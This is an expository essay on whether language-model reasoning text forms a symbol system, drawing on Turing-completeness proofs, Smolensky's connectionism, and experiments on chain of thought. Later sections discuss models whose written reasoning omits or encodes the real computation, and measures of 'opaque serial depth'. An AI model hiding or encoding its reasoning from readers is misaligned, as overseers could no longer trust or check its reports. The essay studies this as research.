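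Moving the simulated machine's head to the right is much harder than moving it to the left, because a rule can depend on a symbol's right-hand neighbor but not its left-hand one. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this by leaving one mark in place while others circulate leftward around the whole string, at two different speeds, until one reaches the right-hand neighbor. With a string of n symbols, a left move takes 2n steps and an ordinary right move takes n(n−1)² + 3n. For 100 symbols, that is 200 steps to move left and 980,400 to move right.

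They can use this method to turn any Turing machine into a Lag system whose rules depend on only two symbols. They applied it to U(15,2), a universal machine with 15 states and two tape symbols that Neary and Woods published in 2009. The result has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Each symbol combines the contents of a tape cell with marks for the machine's state and for movement. Only 16 of the rules output two symbols, and without them the string could never get longer.

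The last step was to make Gemini apply the rules. Schuurmans and colleagues wrote each of the 262 symbols as a pair of tokens and put copies of the whole rule list into one system prompt, the text that comes before every input. Each input was the two current symbols, and the model had to return the one or two symbols that the rule specified. With the temperature at zero and all random seeds fixed, it gave the right output for all 2,027 rules.

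Testing 2,027 cases covers computations of any length, because each call gives Gemini only the same prompt and two symbols, never the whole string. A long computation therefore repeats calls that Schuurmans and colleagues have already checked. By the Church–Turing thesis, the prompted model with extended decoding is a general-purpose computer.

It also meets some of the conditions that an ordinary chain of thought failed. The system can modify an expression by appending an altered copy and deleting the original. It can also interpret expressions, because the string can encode another machine, which the system then runs. In this special case the text is a physical symbol system by almost any reading of the definition. But the decoding loop deletes the symbols and moves the window, so these abilities depend on the loop as well as the model.

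### A rule for every possible context

Schuurmans and colleagues also proved a result in the opposite direction, their Proposition 1. For every deterministic language model with context length N, there is a Lag system that produces the same outputs under extended decoding. The proof is very simple. It constructs a Lag system with one rule for each possible string of N tokens, giving the model's output for that string. This doesn't show that every language model is a symbol system, because the rules only list what the model outputs.

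With V tokens in the vocabulary, the list has V^N rules. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens give 10^5,000 rules, whereas the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Current models accept far longer contexts.

Besides being too long, such a list leaves related cases unconnected. In the coin problem, it would have one entry for the text in which Anna has 17 coins and another for the text in which she has 19. Each rule matches a whole context, so "A" never appears in the list as a part that recurs in different expressions. An explanation of the model's arithmetic would include the general rule that the result is three times A minus 1, whatever number A is.

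The universal Lag system is an example of a better description. Its 262 symbols can form 68,644 pairs, and 2,027 rules cover the ones it needs. These rules come from a much shorter set of patterns that apply to any letters, like the three in the example above. Someone who knows the rules can predict what Gemini will do under that prompt without knowing any of its weights. They can also predict what it will do after an intervention, such as replacing a symbol in the string, as long as the rules cover the new pairs. This is very close to what Geiger and colleagues require of an implementation.

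For a model's ordinary text, nobody has such a list. The network itself is a much shorter description than the table, since even a trillion weights are far fewer than 10^5,000 rules, but it describes the model in terms of weights and activations. Whether there is also a short description in terms of tokens is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the prompt and the task. For example, a model could exactly follow a few rules if the prompt lists them, but follow nothing so simple when it writes an essay.

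### Decoding, precision and efficiency

Schuurmans and colleagues admit that their decoding method might seem peculiar. Developers train a model to predict the token right after its context, but this method puts the model's output somewhere else. A critic could say that the loop makes the model a component of a computer, much as one could build a computer around a chip that only looks up table entries.

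Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, avoid this by using the window itself as the queue. Their transformer adds one token at a time in the ordinary way, and the oldest token drops out of the window. If the window is exactly as long as the queue, the token about to drop out is the one at the front, so the network can attend to it and write the updated version at the end. Tasks that need more memory need a larger window. Li and Wang proved that a window of length s lets the transformer solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s. Earlier proofs needed a window as long as the whole computation, which can be vastly longer. Sokoban puzzles, for example, need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an enormous number of steps.

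Li and Wang's paper also answers an objection about precision. A real model stores numbers with a fixed number of digits, but Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers use more digits as the text gets longer, and some earlier constructions packed the whole contents of the tape into the digits of a single number. The objection is weaker against Merrill and Sabharwal's construction than against the packed tape, because their precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Li and Wang's construction needs no growth in either precision or the number of weights.

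These results assume hard attention, in which a position attends only to the best match or divides its attention equally between several tied matches. Real models use softmax, which gives every earlier position some weight. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. To cover every kind of input, their proof requires relative positional encoding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are. Their construction also belongs to a class of transformers that can generalize from short training examples to longer inputs, which is some evidence that a network could learn such a computation. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) then combined softmax with low precision. The number of bits needed for the attention weights grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm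 of the computation's time or memory. For 2^64 steps, more than any model is likely to take, this double logarithm is 6.

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing-complete and can't even do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length. Rounding eventually makes different positions in the text indistinguishable, and some attention weights become so small that the computer stores them as zero. Despite the apparent contradiction, this theorem and Li and Wang's can both be true, because Li and Wang adjust the positional encoding by a formula whenever they enlarge the window, while Qiao and colleagues hold everything fixed.

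Qiao and colleagues also prove a theorem about transformers with unlimited precision. If one token in an input of length n changes, the output changes by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so in a long enough input the network can't respond to a single changed token with any fixed margin of confidence. The bound hardly limits deep networks at realistic lengths, though, because with 96 layers (ln n)^95 remains larger than n until the input has about 10^264 tokens. Qiao and colleagues also show that the limit can be avoided, since an agent that combines finite-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools is Turing-complete. Schuurmans and colleagues' loop is a simple case of this approach because it keeps the long string outside the model's window.

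Speed was a more serious weakness. In Li and Wang's first construction, each step of the simulated machine takes about s tokens, because the whole queue has to rotate. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces this to s^c, where c can be made arbitrarily small by adding layers and attention heads. For a two-tape machine, c is 0.002 when the number of layers times the number of heads is 6,000. The new construction is faster because it uses many queues of different sizes and rarely has to rotate the large ones. Its attention is also very sparse, with each position attending to only a few earlier tokens at fixed distances.

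Li and Wang also describe a framework called PENCIL, from Yang and colleagues, which erases intermediate steps once they are no longer needed. The window then has to hold only what the computation still requires, and the total number of tokens stays proportional to the number of simulated steps. PENCIL's precision still has to grow with the length of the computation. PENCIL matters to the symbol-system question mainly because it supplies the process of deletion that plain generated text lacks.

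None of these results deals with random sampling. Greedy decoding is legitimate in itself, since a digital circuit also forces a range of voltages into a definite 0 or 1. But people usually run language models with some randomness, and a universal machine needs very many correct steps in a row. Suppose a model sampled the correct output 999,999 times out of a million. With a string of 100 symbols, a single move to the right in the Gemini construction would finish without error only about 37 or 38 percent of the time. Experiments are needed to determine how reliably models carry out long procedures in practice.

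### Universality and ordinary reasoning

Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured from the Gemini result that almost any randomly initialized language model is already a universal computer before it is trained on human text. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) later found evidence for this in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They reduced the universal Lag system to 1,857 rules and 249 symbols. They first found a prompt under which a trained model, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, applied every rule correctly, using an automated search that repeatedly revised the prompt in response to the rules the model still got wrong.

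They then took networks with random weights and trained only a codebook, a pair of additional networks that translate the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the random network and translate its outputs back. When a random network was large enough, they could find a codebook that made it apply all 1,857 rules. This worked for both attention-based networks and recurrent ones, an older type, though the size needed varied with the network's design.

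The codebook can't apply the rules by itself, because it translates symbols one at a time and each rule depends on a combination of two. The random network has to do the combining. The experiment shows that universality requires little of the network, since an untrained network can perform the lookup step while the decoding loop carries out the rest of the computation.

Universality doesn't require a neural network. Schuurmans and colleagues proved that extended decoding also makes a 4-gram model universal. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the next word based on the previous three, so it is only slightly more elaborate than the crude program that failed the coin problem. With the right table, it can run any algorithm, including one that solves coin problems, but a table of ordinary English word frequencies makes it produce rambling sentences.

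Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a trained model differs from an untrained one in *programmability*, the ease of finding a prompt that produces the behavior one wants. They say failures at planning or logic do not reveal a limit on what the model can compute, because some prompt would produce the right behavior. That such a prompt exists follows from the theorem, but this is a weak explanation of a failure, since the prompt might have to be a complete program in an obscure code, and the same explanation would apply to the untrained network. Knowing that a better prompt exists also doesn't help us understand what a model was doing with the digits it wrote when it got a long division wrong.

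Universality partly settles one of Newell and Simon's requirements, that for every process the machine can carry out, there is an expression that designates it. Anything a language model does on a computer is computable, so a universal system must have some text that makes it produce the same results, even for a skill such as ending a line of verse well. But we don't know how to write a text that simply calls up such a skill by name. The only text we know how to write that would work is a description of the model itself, with its billions of weights, which the system would then simulate one tiny step at a time.

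## The case that the text is an approximate rule interpreter run by a subsymbolic process

With the right prompt and decoding loop, a language model can apply a list of rules exactly, but this doesn't settle how well rules describe the text it writes in ordinary use. In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argued that people's deliberate, step-by-step reasoning follows verbal rules closely but never exactly, because the process that recalls and applies the rules is subsymbolic. If we extend his view to language models, a model writing a chain of thought resembles a person working through instructions, with a neural network reading and writing the steps.

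### The conceptual and subconceptual levels

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, distinguished two levels of describing a mind or a network. The conceptual level uses the concepts people consciously apply to a task, while the subconceptual level uses the values of individual units, which stand for finer features. For example, one network of the time learned to form the past tense of English verbs. At the conceptual level, it turns "go" into "went". At the subconceptual level, each verb is a pattern over many sound features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and many verbs share each feature.

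He also distinguished two kinds of mental processing. A novice uses the *conscious rule interpreter* to follow instructions one at a time, for example from a physics textbook. The *intuitive processor* handles perception, practiced movement, fluent speech and an expert's sense of how to solve a problem. Verbal rules are useful to a culture because many people can access them, different people can check that they reach the same result, and beginners can apply them with little experience of the subject. Smolensky's later essay *Cognition* (2012) connects such rules with the clerks who did long calculations by hand before computers. The clerks needed instructions they could follow without a mathematician's intuition, and the theory of discrete computation formalizes such instructions. A Turing machine is therefore a natural model of the rule interpreter, but intuition might work quite differently.

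The symbolic tradition assumed that an expert's intuition also consists of rules, which the expert no longer notices. Smolensky rejected this. His *subsymbolic hypothesis*, statement (8) in the 1988 article, describes the intuitive processor as "a subconceptual connectionist dynamical system" and adds that this system "does not admit a complete, formal, and precise conceptual-level description." A connectionist system is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Its state is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and an equation determines how the numbers change. The weights in the equation hold the system's knowledge. A conscious concept corresponds to a complex pattern over many units, so the equation says nothing about concepts directly. (A transformer computes in a fixed series of layers and doesn't settle over time as many of these networks did, but its knowledge also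 lies in its weights.)

Critics objected that a complete conceptual-level description must exist in principle. Smolensky replied that he had denied only that a *tractable* one exists, meaning one that scientists can use to build models, predict and explain. The table with one rule for every possible context is far too long to be tractable in this sense.

Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, imagined three systems carrying out the same mental process: a brain, a network running a subsymbolic model of it, and a conventional computer running a symbolic model of it. He then set out how exact a description of each system can be at each level. The question marks are his, and a dash means he made no entry.

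| Level of description | Brain | Subsymbolic network | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, for intuition | ? | Rough approximation | Exact |
| Conceptual, for conscious rule application | ? | Good approximation | Exact |
| Subconceptual | Good approximation | Exact | – |
| Neural | Exact | – | – |

Smolensky compared subsymbolic and symbolic models with quantum and classical mechanics. Taken literally, Newton's laws are false, but quantum theory explains why they hold almost exactly for large, slow objects. In his 1988 reply to critics, he called this relation *refinement*, to distinguish it from implementation. A Lisp program does exactly what the rules of Lisp require on any machine that properly implements Lisp, whereas a Newtonian calculation that relies on strict determinism goes wrong for a single electron. He therefore disagreed both with people who expected neural networks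 to eliminate symbolic theories and with those who, like the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, thought networks could at best implement them. He expected the symbolic description to become more accurate in certain limits, for instance as the number of units grows or as stored patterns overlap less.

### A rule interpreter built from language ability

One could model a person as two separate devices, a symbolic one for rules and a network for intuition. Smolensky saw problems with this. It was unclear how the devices would communicate, or how practice would turn a rule into a skill. He proposed to run the rule interpreter on the same network as intuition, using the network's ability to process language:

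1. Someone states the rules as sentences of the form "if this condition holds, do this action", and the network stores each sentence as a pattern in an associative memory. In such a memory, part of a stored pattern can bring back the whole.
2. When the network is in a situation where a rule's condition holds, the pattern for that condition becomes active and the memory restores the rest of the rule.
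3. The network is now in the same position as if a teacher had just stated the rule. Its language ability interprets the sentence and carries out the action.
4. The action leads to a new situation, whose pattern recalls another rule, and the cycle repeats.

In 1987 the third step was the main obstacle, because researchers did not know how to make a network represent and interpret verbal instructions. Language models can now do this. Suppose a prompt states that orders over 20 kilos go by freight and that freight orders need a loading dock. Given an order of 26 kilos, the model writes, "26 is more than 20, so this order goes by freight. Freight orders need a loading dock, so I should ask whether the customer has one."

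The example follows the four steps fairly closely but differs at each one. First, Smolensky's network stores the rules in its connections, while these rules are in the prompt. His 1988 version allows for this, since it mentions verbal rules "whether resident in memory or on paper". A procedure the model learned in training, such as long division, is stored in the weights, as he proposed.

In the second step, attention can find the relevant rule much as an associative memory would. But Smolensky's memory restores one rule at a time, which he used to explain why people follow verbal instructions in sequence. Attention can draw on both shipping rules at once, so a model might get from 26 kilos to the loading dock without writing "freight". In the third step, the model's action is usually to write more text, and it needs a scaffold to do anything else. Finally, the sentence "this order goes by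 freight" helps recall the second rule, as in Smolensky's cycle. In his network, though, the new pattern replaces the old one, while an outdated line stays in the token stream and can still recall a rule that no longer applies.

Sampling also makes the states exactly symbolic, which Smolensky did not anticipate. In his network, a pattern of activity can be slightly off, so both the states and the steps between them are only approximately symbolic. In a token stream, the model has either written "26" or written something else, so only the steps are approximate. Small numerical deviations therefore don't build up in the text, although a single wrong token can ruin everything after it.

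Smolensky's network also learns from following rules. After enough practice, its connections produce the answer before the slower process of recalling a rule can start. He called knowledge in the form of recallable rules *S-knowledge* and knowledge built into the connections *P-knowledge*. People acquire S-knowledge quickly, sometimes just by repeating a sentence, but can use only one rule at a time. P-knowledge works in parallel, takes much more experience to acquire and depends heavily on context. His example of this dependence was a child who first says "went" correctly and later says "goed". The connections that produced "went" when the child knew only a few, mostly irregular verbs stop working when the child learns many regular ones.

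A language model acquires the two kinds of knowledge in a different order, getting an enormous amount of P-knowledge from training and then S-knowledge from a prompt. Its weights stay fixed while it writes, so following the shipping rules a thousand times in one conversation does not turn them into P-knowledge, and developers would have to train it further to do that.

### Pencil and paper, and talking to oneself

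*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, a 1986 chapter by the psychologist David Rumelhart with Smolensky and others, considers how people can do mathematics and logic if their brains work mainly by matching patterns. Rumelhart and his co-authors proposed that people use external symbols to break a hard problem into steps they can perceive at a glance. Few people can see the product of two three-digit numbers at a glance. With pencil and paper, they only need to recognize products such as 7 times 5, write each digit in the right place and look at the page again. With practice, some can imagine the page instead. A chain of thought is more like working on paper than like an internal memory for rules, because the model writes a digit and later takes it as input.

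In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the related proposal that the stream of conscious thought is a serial virtual machine running on the brain's parallel hardware, which did not evolve for that purpose. A virtual machine exists only as a pattern of operations on another machine, as when one computer emulates another. Dennett thought people acquire the serial machine largely through language and habits such as talking to themselves. He imagined an early human who asks for help aloud when nobody else is there, hears the question and answers it. Speaking and listening would let one part of the brain use information that another part holds.

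Generated text could help a transformer in a similar way, by making the results of the last layers in one pass available to the first layers in the next. Neither proposal requires the underlying system to follow its written rules perfectly. People also make mistakes when they work on paper, and Rumelhart's account explains why paper still helps them.

### Tasks on which a chain of thought lowers accuracy

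Touretzky (1987), in *Issues in Symbol Processing*, argued that if networks have no adequate symbolic description, their supporters should be able to point to mental phenomena that networks explain and symbolic theories do not. In a comment published with Smolensky's 1988 article, he gave the example of a thermostat. The rule "turn on the furnace when the temperature is below the setting" describes the thermostat well, even if the switch bounces for a few milliseconds as it closes. A network's departures from symbolic rules might be just as trivial. Smolensky replied that a good theory would derive the rule from the equations for the switch. It would also predict how long the bouncing lasts and when the thermostat fails to follow the rule at all, for instance because the temperature changes too rapidly.

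Researchers can look for more serious departures in language models by comparing answers with and without a chain of thought. If the text is a rule interpreter running on an intuitive processor, writing out steps should help when there are rules to follow, but may hurt when the network's intuition is better than any rule it can state. The interpreter and the intuitive processor need not be separate devices. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats human deliberation as a long chain of thought and a learned habit, without a separate "system 2". This is close to Smolensky's view.

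Chain of thought does seem to help most where this account predicts. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, covering over 100 papers and 20 datasets, in which chain of thought consistently improved mathematical and symbolic reasoning but helped little or not at all on many other tasks.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested chain of thought on six kinds of task from psychological research in which deliberation makes people perform worse. It lowered the models' accuracy on three of them: learning statistical patterns without being told the rule, visual recognition, and classifying items by a pattern that has exceptions. In a typical task of the first kind, participants see sequences of letters that follow a hidden artificial grammar and then judge whether new sequences fit it (*Inference-Time Reasoning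 Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026). Griffiths, a co-author of the study by Liu and colleagues, takes the drops in accuracy as evidence that language does not capture all of human cognition, in a contribution to Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues' symposium *The role of language in human and machine intelligence* (2025).

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 8,594 problems from nine datasets. In each problem, the model sees a few pairs of inputs and outputs that follow one unstated rule, such as reversing a list, and must give the output for a new input. Models did better when they answered directly than when they first wrote a chain of thought, by 5.1 percentage points on average, a relative improvement of about 20%. The relative improvement was about 42% on puzzles based on grids and other symbolic patterns and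 10% on text. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of examples, the advantage of direct answering grew as they added examples.

Part of the cause was the distance that the reasoning put between the examples and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, their accuracy generally fell as the recitation or countdown grew longer. When Zheng and colleagues put the model's own reasoning before the examples instead, accuracy rose substantially but remained lower than when the model answered directly. On two datasets, reciting or counting did less harm than reasoning about the problem, so the content of the reasoning was evidently part of the cause too.

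Models were also better at applying a correct rule they were given than at working out the rule from examples. This fits Smolensky's account, in which following a stated rule and having an intuition are different abilities. On MiniSCAN, a dataset of translations into an artificial language, models both worked out the rule and applied it correctly on only 5.32% of the problems, yet they answered 16.65% correctly with a chain of thought. At least two-thirds of the correct answers must therefore have another explanation, and Zheng and colleagues attribute them to an implicit process like the one behind direct answers. Among the correct answers, cases where the stated rule was wrong but direct answering succeeded were more common than cases where the stated rule was right but direct answering failed. They were 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN and 7.5 times as common on a dataset of number lists.

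This is indirect evidence for two processes. The direct answers came from separate runs, so they show what a model can do without a chain of thought, not what happened inside one. A wrong rule can also give the right output for a particular input. Older reasoning models did not do much better than models that answered directly. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 28.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly. The reasoning models generated about 40 times as many tokens as the direct-answering models.

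Some other explanations do not involve intuition. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes failures of long reasoning to the limited capacity of attention, and describes work by Wu and colleagues that attributes them to errors accumulating from step to step. Together these could explain why recitation does some harm and faulty reasoning does more, but they less easily explain why models reach correct answers after stating a wrong rule.

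Results from more recent models are mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the US law school admission test, which consists largely of logical reasoning and reading comprehension. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with extended thinking and 95.5% without it. It answered 38 questions correctly only with thinking and 3 only without. The two-process account predicts this improvement on a test of explicit reasoning.

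Palindromes are a harder case because thinking made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate on the palindrome test in *SyntaxBench* (2026). Writing out the steps should have helped, since there is an obvious rule for checking whether a word is a palindrome. Gemma4-31B performed about equally well with and without thinking on such character-level tasks. The paper suggests that reasoning adds variation in format to tasks the models already do almost perfectly.

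Smolensky's account predicts nothing if every loss counts as good intuition and every gain as good rule following. A defender could say, for example, that Qwen is so practiced that it no longer needs the rule. The same problem can easily arise with social understanding. Extended thinking helped with questions about social intent in *BrainBench* (2026), but in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), longer deliberation went with failure on questions about what other people believe. Researchers therefore have to classify the tasks before they see the results. The evidence from Liu and colleagues is especially useful for this because they chose their tasks from experiments on people.

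### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that if symbolic descriptions are only approximate, then symbolic theories are false and the symbols they posit do not exist. He made this argument in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a comment published with Smolensky's 1988 article, and thought the consequence was more radical than Smolensky admitted.

His analogy was caloric, the invisible fluid that Lavoisier thought caused heat. Theories based on caloric made increasingly accurate predictions for many years, until the kinetic theory explained heat better by the motion of molecules and physicists concluded that caloric did not exist. Stich acknowledged that a failed theory can be about real things. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, not that the planets were imaginary. The old entities survive if the new theory contains something we could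 identify with them, which Stich admitted is a matter of judgment.

He judged that mental symbols are like caloric, the fluid once thought to explain heat. If someone stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante, a symbolic model can record the change by adding a "not" to a stored structure. When a network learns to answer the same question differently, weights change throughout it, and generally no identifiable group of units represents the proposition both before and after the change.

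Smolensky replied that the history of heat supports the opposite conclusion. Physicists abandoned caloric but kept the laws of thermodynamics, and the kinetic theory explained why those laws work. He expected that we would likewise keep symbols but come to see them as more abstract than we had thought, arising from the interaction of simpler things. Under his principle of approximate explanation, higher-level laws give genuine explanations in the circumstances where a lower-level theory implies that they hold closely enough, and they are often the only explanations available.

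Stich's argument is weaker against generated text than against hidden mental symbols. If a model writes "The hippie did not touch the debutante", the "not" is a separate item in the computer's memory, and a programmer can delete it while leaving the other words in place. The word might not function as a negation, but we could test that in the same way as the names and numbers in the coin problem. If it passes the test across a wide range of cases, failures in other cases limit the range of the explanation, but the function is still real within that range.

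Smolensky's reply also assumes that we can derive from the lower-level theory where the approximation holds. Physicists can do this for the gas laws, but nobody can yet derive from a language model's weights when it will follow the rules in its text. The gas laws were useful long before anyone could derive them, and measured regularities in generated text can be useful too. But without a derivation, we have to test each new kind of prompt to see whether the rules still hold.

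## The case that the reasoning is in the hidden states and tokens only store its results

Smolensky's account gives written rules a part in reasoning, even though the network follows them imperfectly. A more skeptical view holds that the reasoning takes place in the hidden states and that the text only stores its results. In one version of this view, Levy and colleagues accept that a model depends on the tokens it writes, but deny that reading those tokens as English can show us how it reasons. In the other, Wenshuo Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that most of the reasoning happens in the hidden states and that the text is only a partial report of it.

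### Tokens as the state of a computation

Levy and colleagues ask you to imagine being in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory resets to what it was when you came in. In each interval you can read the board and add a single word. You could still solve a long problem by writing down intermediate results. But you might do several calculations in your head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations that only you understand. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misjudge how you solved the problem.

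The person in the room corresponds to the network, each interval to a forward pass, and the board to the token stream. Levy and colleagues therefore call the tokens the *state* of a computation, meaning what the process needs to continue. A state differs from a log of past steps because many histories can lead to the same state. A chess position, for example, doesn't show the order of the moves that led to it.

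Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in many counting problems. The first is 1, and each later one is a sum of products of the earlier ones:

Cₙ = C₀Cₙ₋₁ + C₁Cₙ₋₂ + … + Cₙ₋₁C₀

Suppose a simple function takes the numbers so far, calculates the next one and adds it to the list. After six calls the list is 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. If the function calculates 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, it needs all five earlier numbers, but the list doesn't include any of these multiplications. The list also doesn't show which formula the function used. Another formula multiplies the latest number by (4n+2)/(n+2), where n is that number's position counting from 0, and gets from 14 to 42 by multiplying by 3. Levy and colleagues also imagine a function that calculates two numbers per call and writes only the second, so that it reaches 42 in three calls. The example shows that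 written steps can be correct and necessary and still leave out most of the computation.

In a variation on the example, the list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The function now subtracts 10 from each number it receives, does the same calculation as before, and adds 10 to the result. At the end it subtracts 10 from the last number and reports 42. It works as well as the original, but anyone who takes "24" at face value misunderstands its role. A token's meaning for the system that uses it can therefore differ from its ordinary meaning. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" might likewise encode something unrelated.

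Both examples show what is possible, but we need experiments to find out what language models do. There is also reason to expect models to use words with their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, and that treating words as people do helps with this. In reply to Levy and colleagues, they add that a chain of thought often lays out the method, because models imitate written human reasoning. A model might well write out the five products, whereas the Catalan function never does.

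This argument gets weaker the more developers train a model on whether its final answers are correct, because such training rewards any wording that helps the model reach them. Levy and colleagues concede that training on human text may bias models toward ordinary meanings, and that an elaborate code would take extra computation. The shifted list is therefore a good reason to test any reading of the text before trusting it, though it is only weak evidence that models usually write in a code.

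### Wang's three hypotheses

Wang's question is which part of the system mainly carries the reasoning. There are three candidates, and each leads to different predictions:

- If the hidden states carry it, a model's activations should often contain a conclusion before the text states it, or when the text never does. Changing the activations should change the answer even if the text is incomplete or misleading.
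- If the visible text carries it, changing the content of a written step should be the most effective way to change the answer. The model should also settle on its answer in step with the text.
- If serial computation of any form carries it, other ways of spending the same amount of computation should help about as much as meaningful steps.

Wang favors the first hypothesis, that the reasoning is in the hidden states. Models' written reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer, which counts against the second hypothesis. The third explains why models sometimes keep part of the benefit when experimenters replace the steps with meaningless filler, but it doesn't explain why particular activations matter so much. In other studies that Wang reviews, researchers used a model's activations to predict whether its answer would be correct before the model had written the answer out.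 They also improved reasoning by adjusting a few internal features without asking for a chain of thought. Many of these studies didn't hold the amount of computation constant, so Wang calls the first hypothesis a default, not a settled conclusion.

Wang also compared three kinds of methods on two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, giving each kind the same amount of computation. The first used written steps, the second adjusted the activations directly, and the third used the computation to search or to vote among several answers.

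| Task | What Wang intended it to represent | Best kind of method | Lead over the runner-up, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K-Platinum) | Ordinary reasoning | Adjusting activations | 1.9 |
| Questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA) | Tasks in which a written plan is part of the procedure | Written steps | 2.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Tasks that reward search | More computation | 3.4 |
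| Programming (HumanEval+) | A mixture | No consistent winner | 0.6 |

Wang therefore accepts much of the other two hypotheses. The text is part of the reasoning when the task makes success depend on it, and the amount of computation matters most when the task is mainly a search. But written steps did better on HotpotQA partly because the setup made document retrieval depend on the model's written plan.

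The case for hidden states would weaken, and might be overturned, if experiments that held computation equal repeatedly showed that changes to written steps affect answers more than comparable changes to activations, or that extra computation alone produces the same gains. Each change also needs a control. For a meaningful written step, the control could be an equally long text that lacks the relevant content.

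Wang's most direct comparison of text and activations used a set of hidden features that seemed to carry the reasoning. On school mathematics, removing these features lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a sham intervention did. Removing the features while keeping the text also lowered accuracy by 4.9 points more than corrupting the text while keeping the features. On HotpotQA, corrupting the text did more harm than removing the features, by 1.9 points.

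These results are weaker evidence against a symbol system than they seem. If the text is a symbol system that runs on the network, a written "17" can affect later steps only through the activations it produces. Overwriting the voltages in a chip's memory could also change a program's result, and this wouldn't show that the chip runs no program. To be evidence against a symbol system, the features must contain something that the model didn't get from the text, such as a conclusion that hasn't been written yet. Wang tested for this on school mathematics. A prediction from the features at the end of the prompt scored 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a lot still depends on the later steps.

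The choice of task matters too. School mathematics problems take only a few steps, so a network may be able to do much of the work in a single pass. A problem that takes thousands of steps is different, because a result that stays in the hidden states can pass through only a limited number of layers.

### What one forward pass leaves for the next

Levy and colleagues call the token sequence "the sole carrier of information between cycles." This can be true even if reasoning continues in hidden states from one token to the next. A computer has to save only the tokens between cycles, but information can still travel from earlier tokens to later ones through the hidden states.

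The computer only has to save the tokens, because it can recompute the key-value cache from them. But the vectors at an earlier position still reach later positions through attention, without passing through the token the model sampled there. In another experiment, Qasim and colleagues moved the vectors from a run on one task into a run on another. Whichever layer they made the switch at, the output probabilities exactly matched those of the run the vectors came from, so the vectors determined the output.

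The whiteboard analogy needs a correction to allow for this. Your memory is still wiped every ten seconds, but as you reread each word, you have exactly the same thoughts you had the first time you read it. You can use those thoughts as well as the words, so you may not need to write down a result you will work out again anyway.

However, an unwritten result can only move up through the network. Suppose a four-layer network is solving the coin problem, where the answer is 3 × 17 − 1. If the second layer calculates 51 at one position, the third layer can fetch it at a later position and subtract 1, and the fourth can use the resulting 50. But the first two layers can't use the 51 at any later position, and no layer is left to work on the fourth layer's output. If the model writes "50", the number enters the next pass at the bottom, and all four layers can use it.

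Xi Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe this limit and propose a network that avoids it by feeding the top layer's vector back to the bottom along with the token. In an ordinary transformer, only the sampled token returns to the bottom. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the top layer's vector has thousands of numbers.

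Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure the limit as *opaque serial depth*, the longest chain of elementary operations a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read, such as a token. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, they calculate an upper bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens, so doubling the length adds only 8 operations. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different measure and estimate that a typical transformer with vectors of 4,000 numbers is less than twice as deep at a billion tokens as at one token. Most of these operations only add up long lists of numbers, so 4,000 of them amount to far fewer than 4,000 steps of reasoning.

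For Levy and colleagues' version, this means that the text can be even less complete than the Catalan example suggests. An intermediate result need not appear in the text, even in coded form, if each pass recomputes it from other tokens. For Wenshuo Wang's version, it means that hidden reasoning can continue across positions, but the number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Most of the computation between one token and the next may still happen in the hidden states. But in a calculation with many more sequential steps than the network has layers, some tokens have to carry intermediate results. They might do so in coded form, since Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as readable if it learned them from human text, even when later training has made its writing hard to follow.

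The text also does more than store results from the hidden states when random sampling, rather than the activations, determines which of two methods the model starts with.

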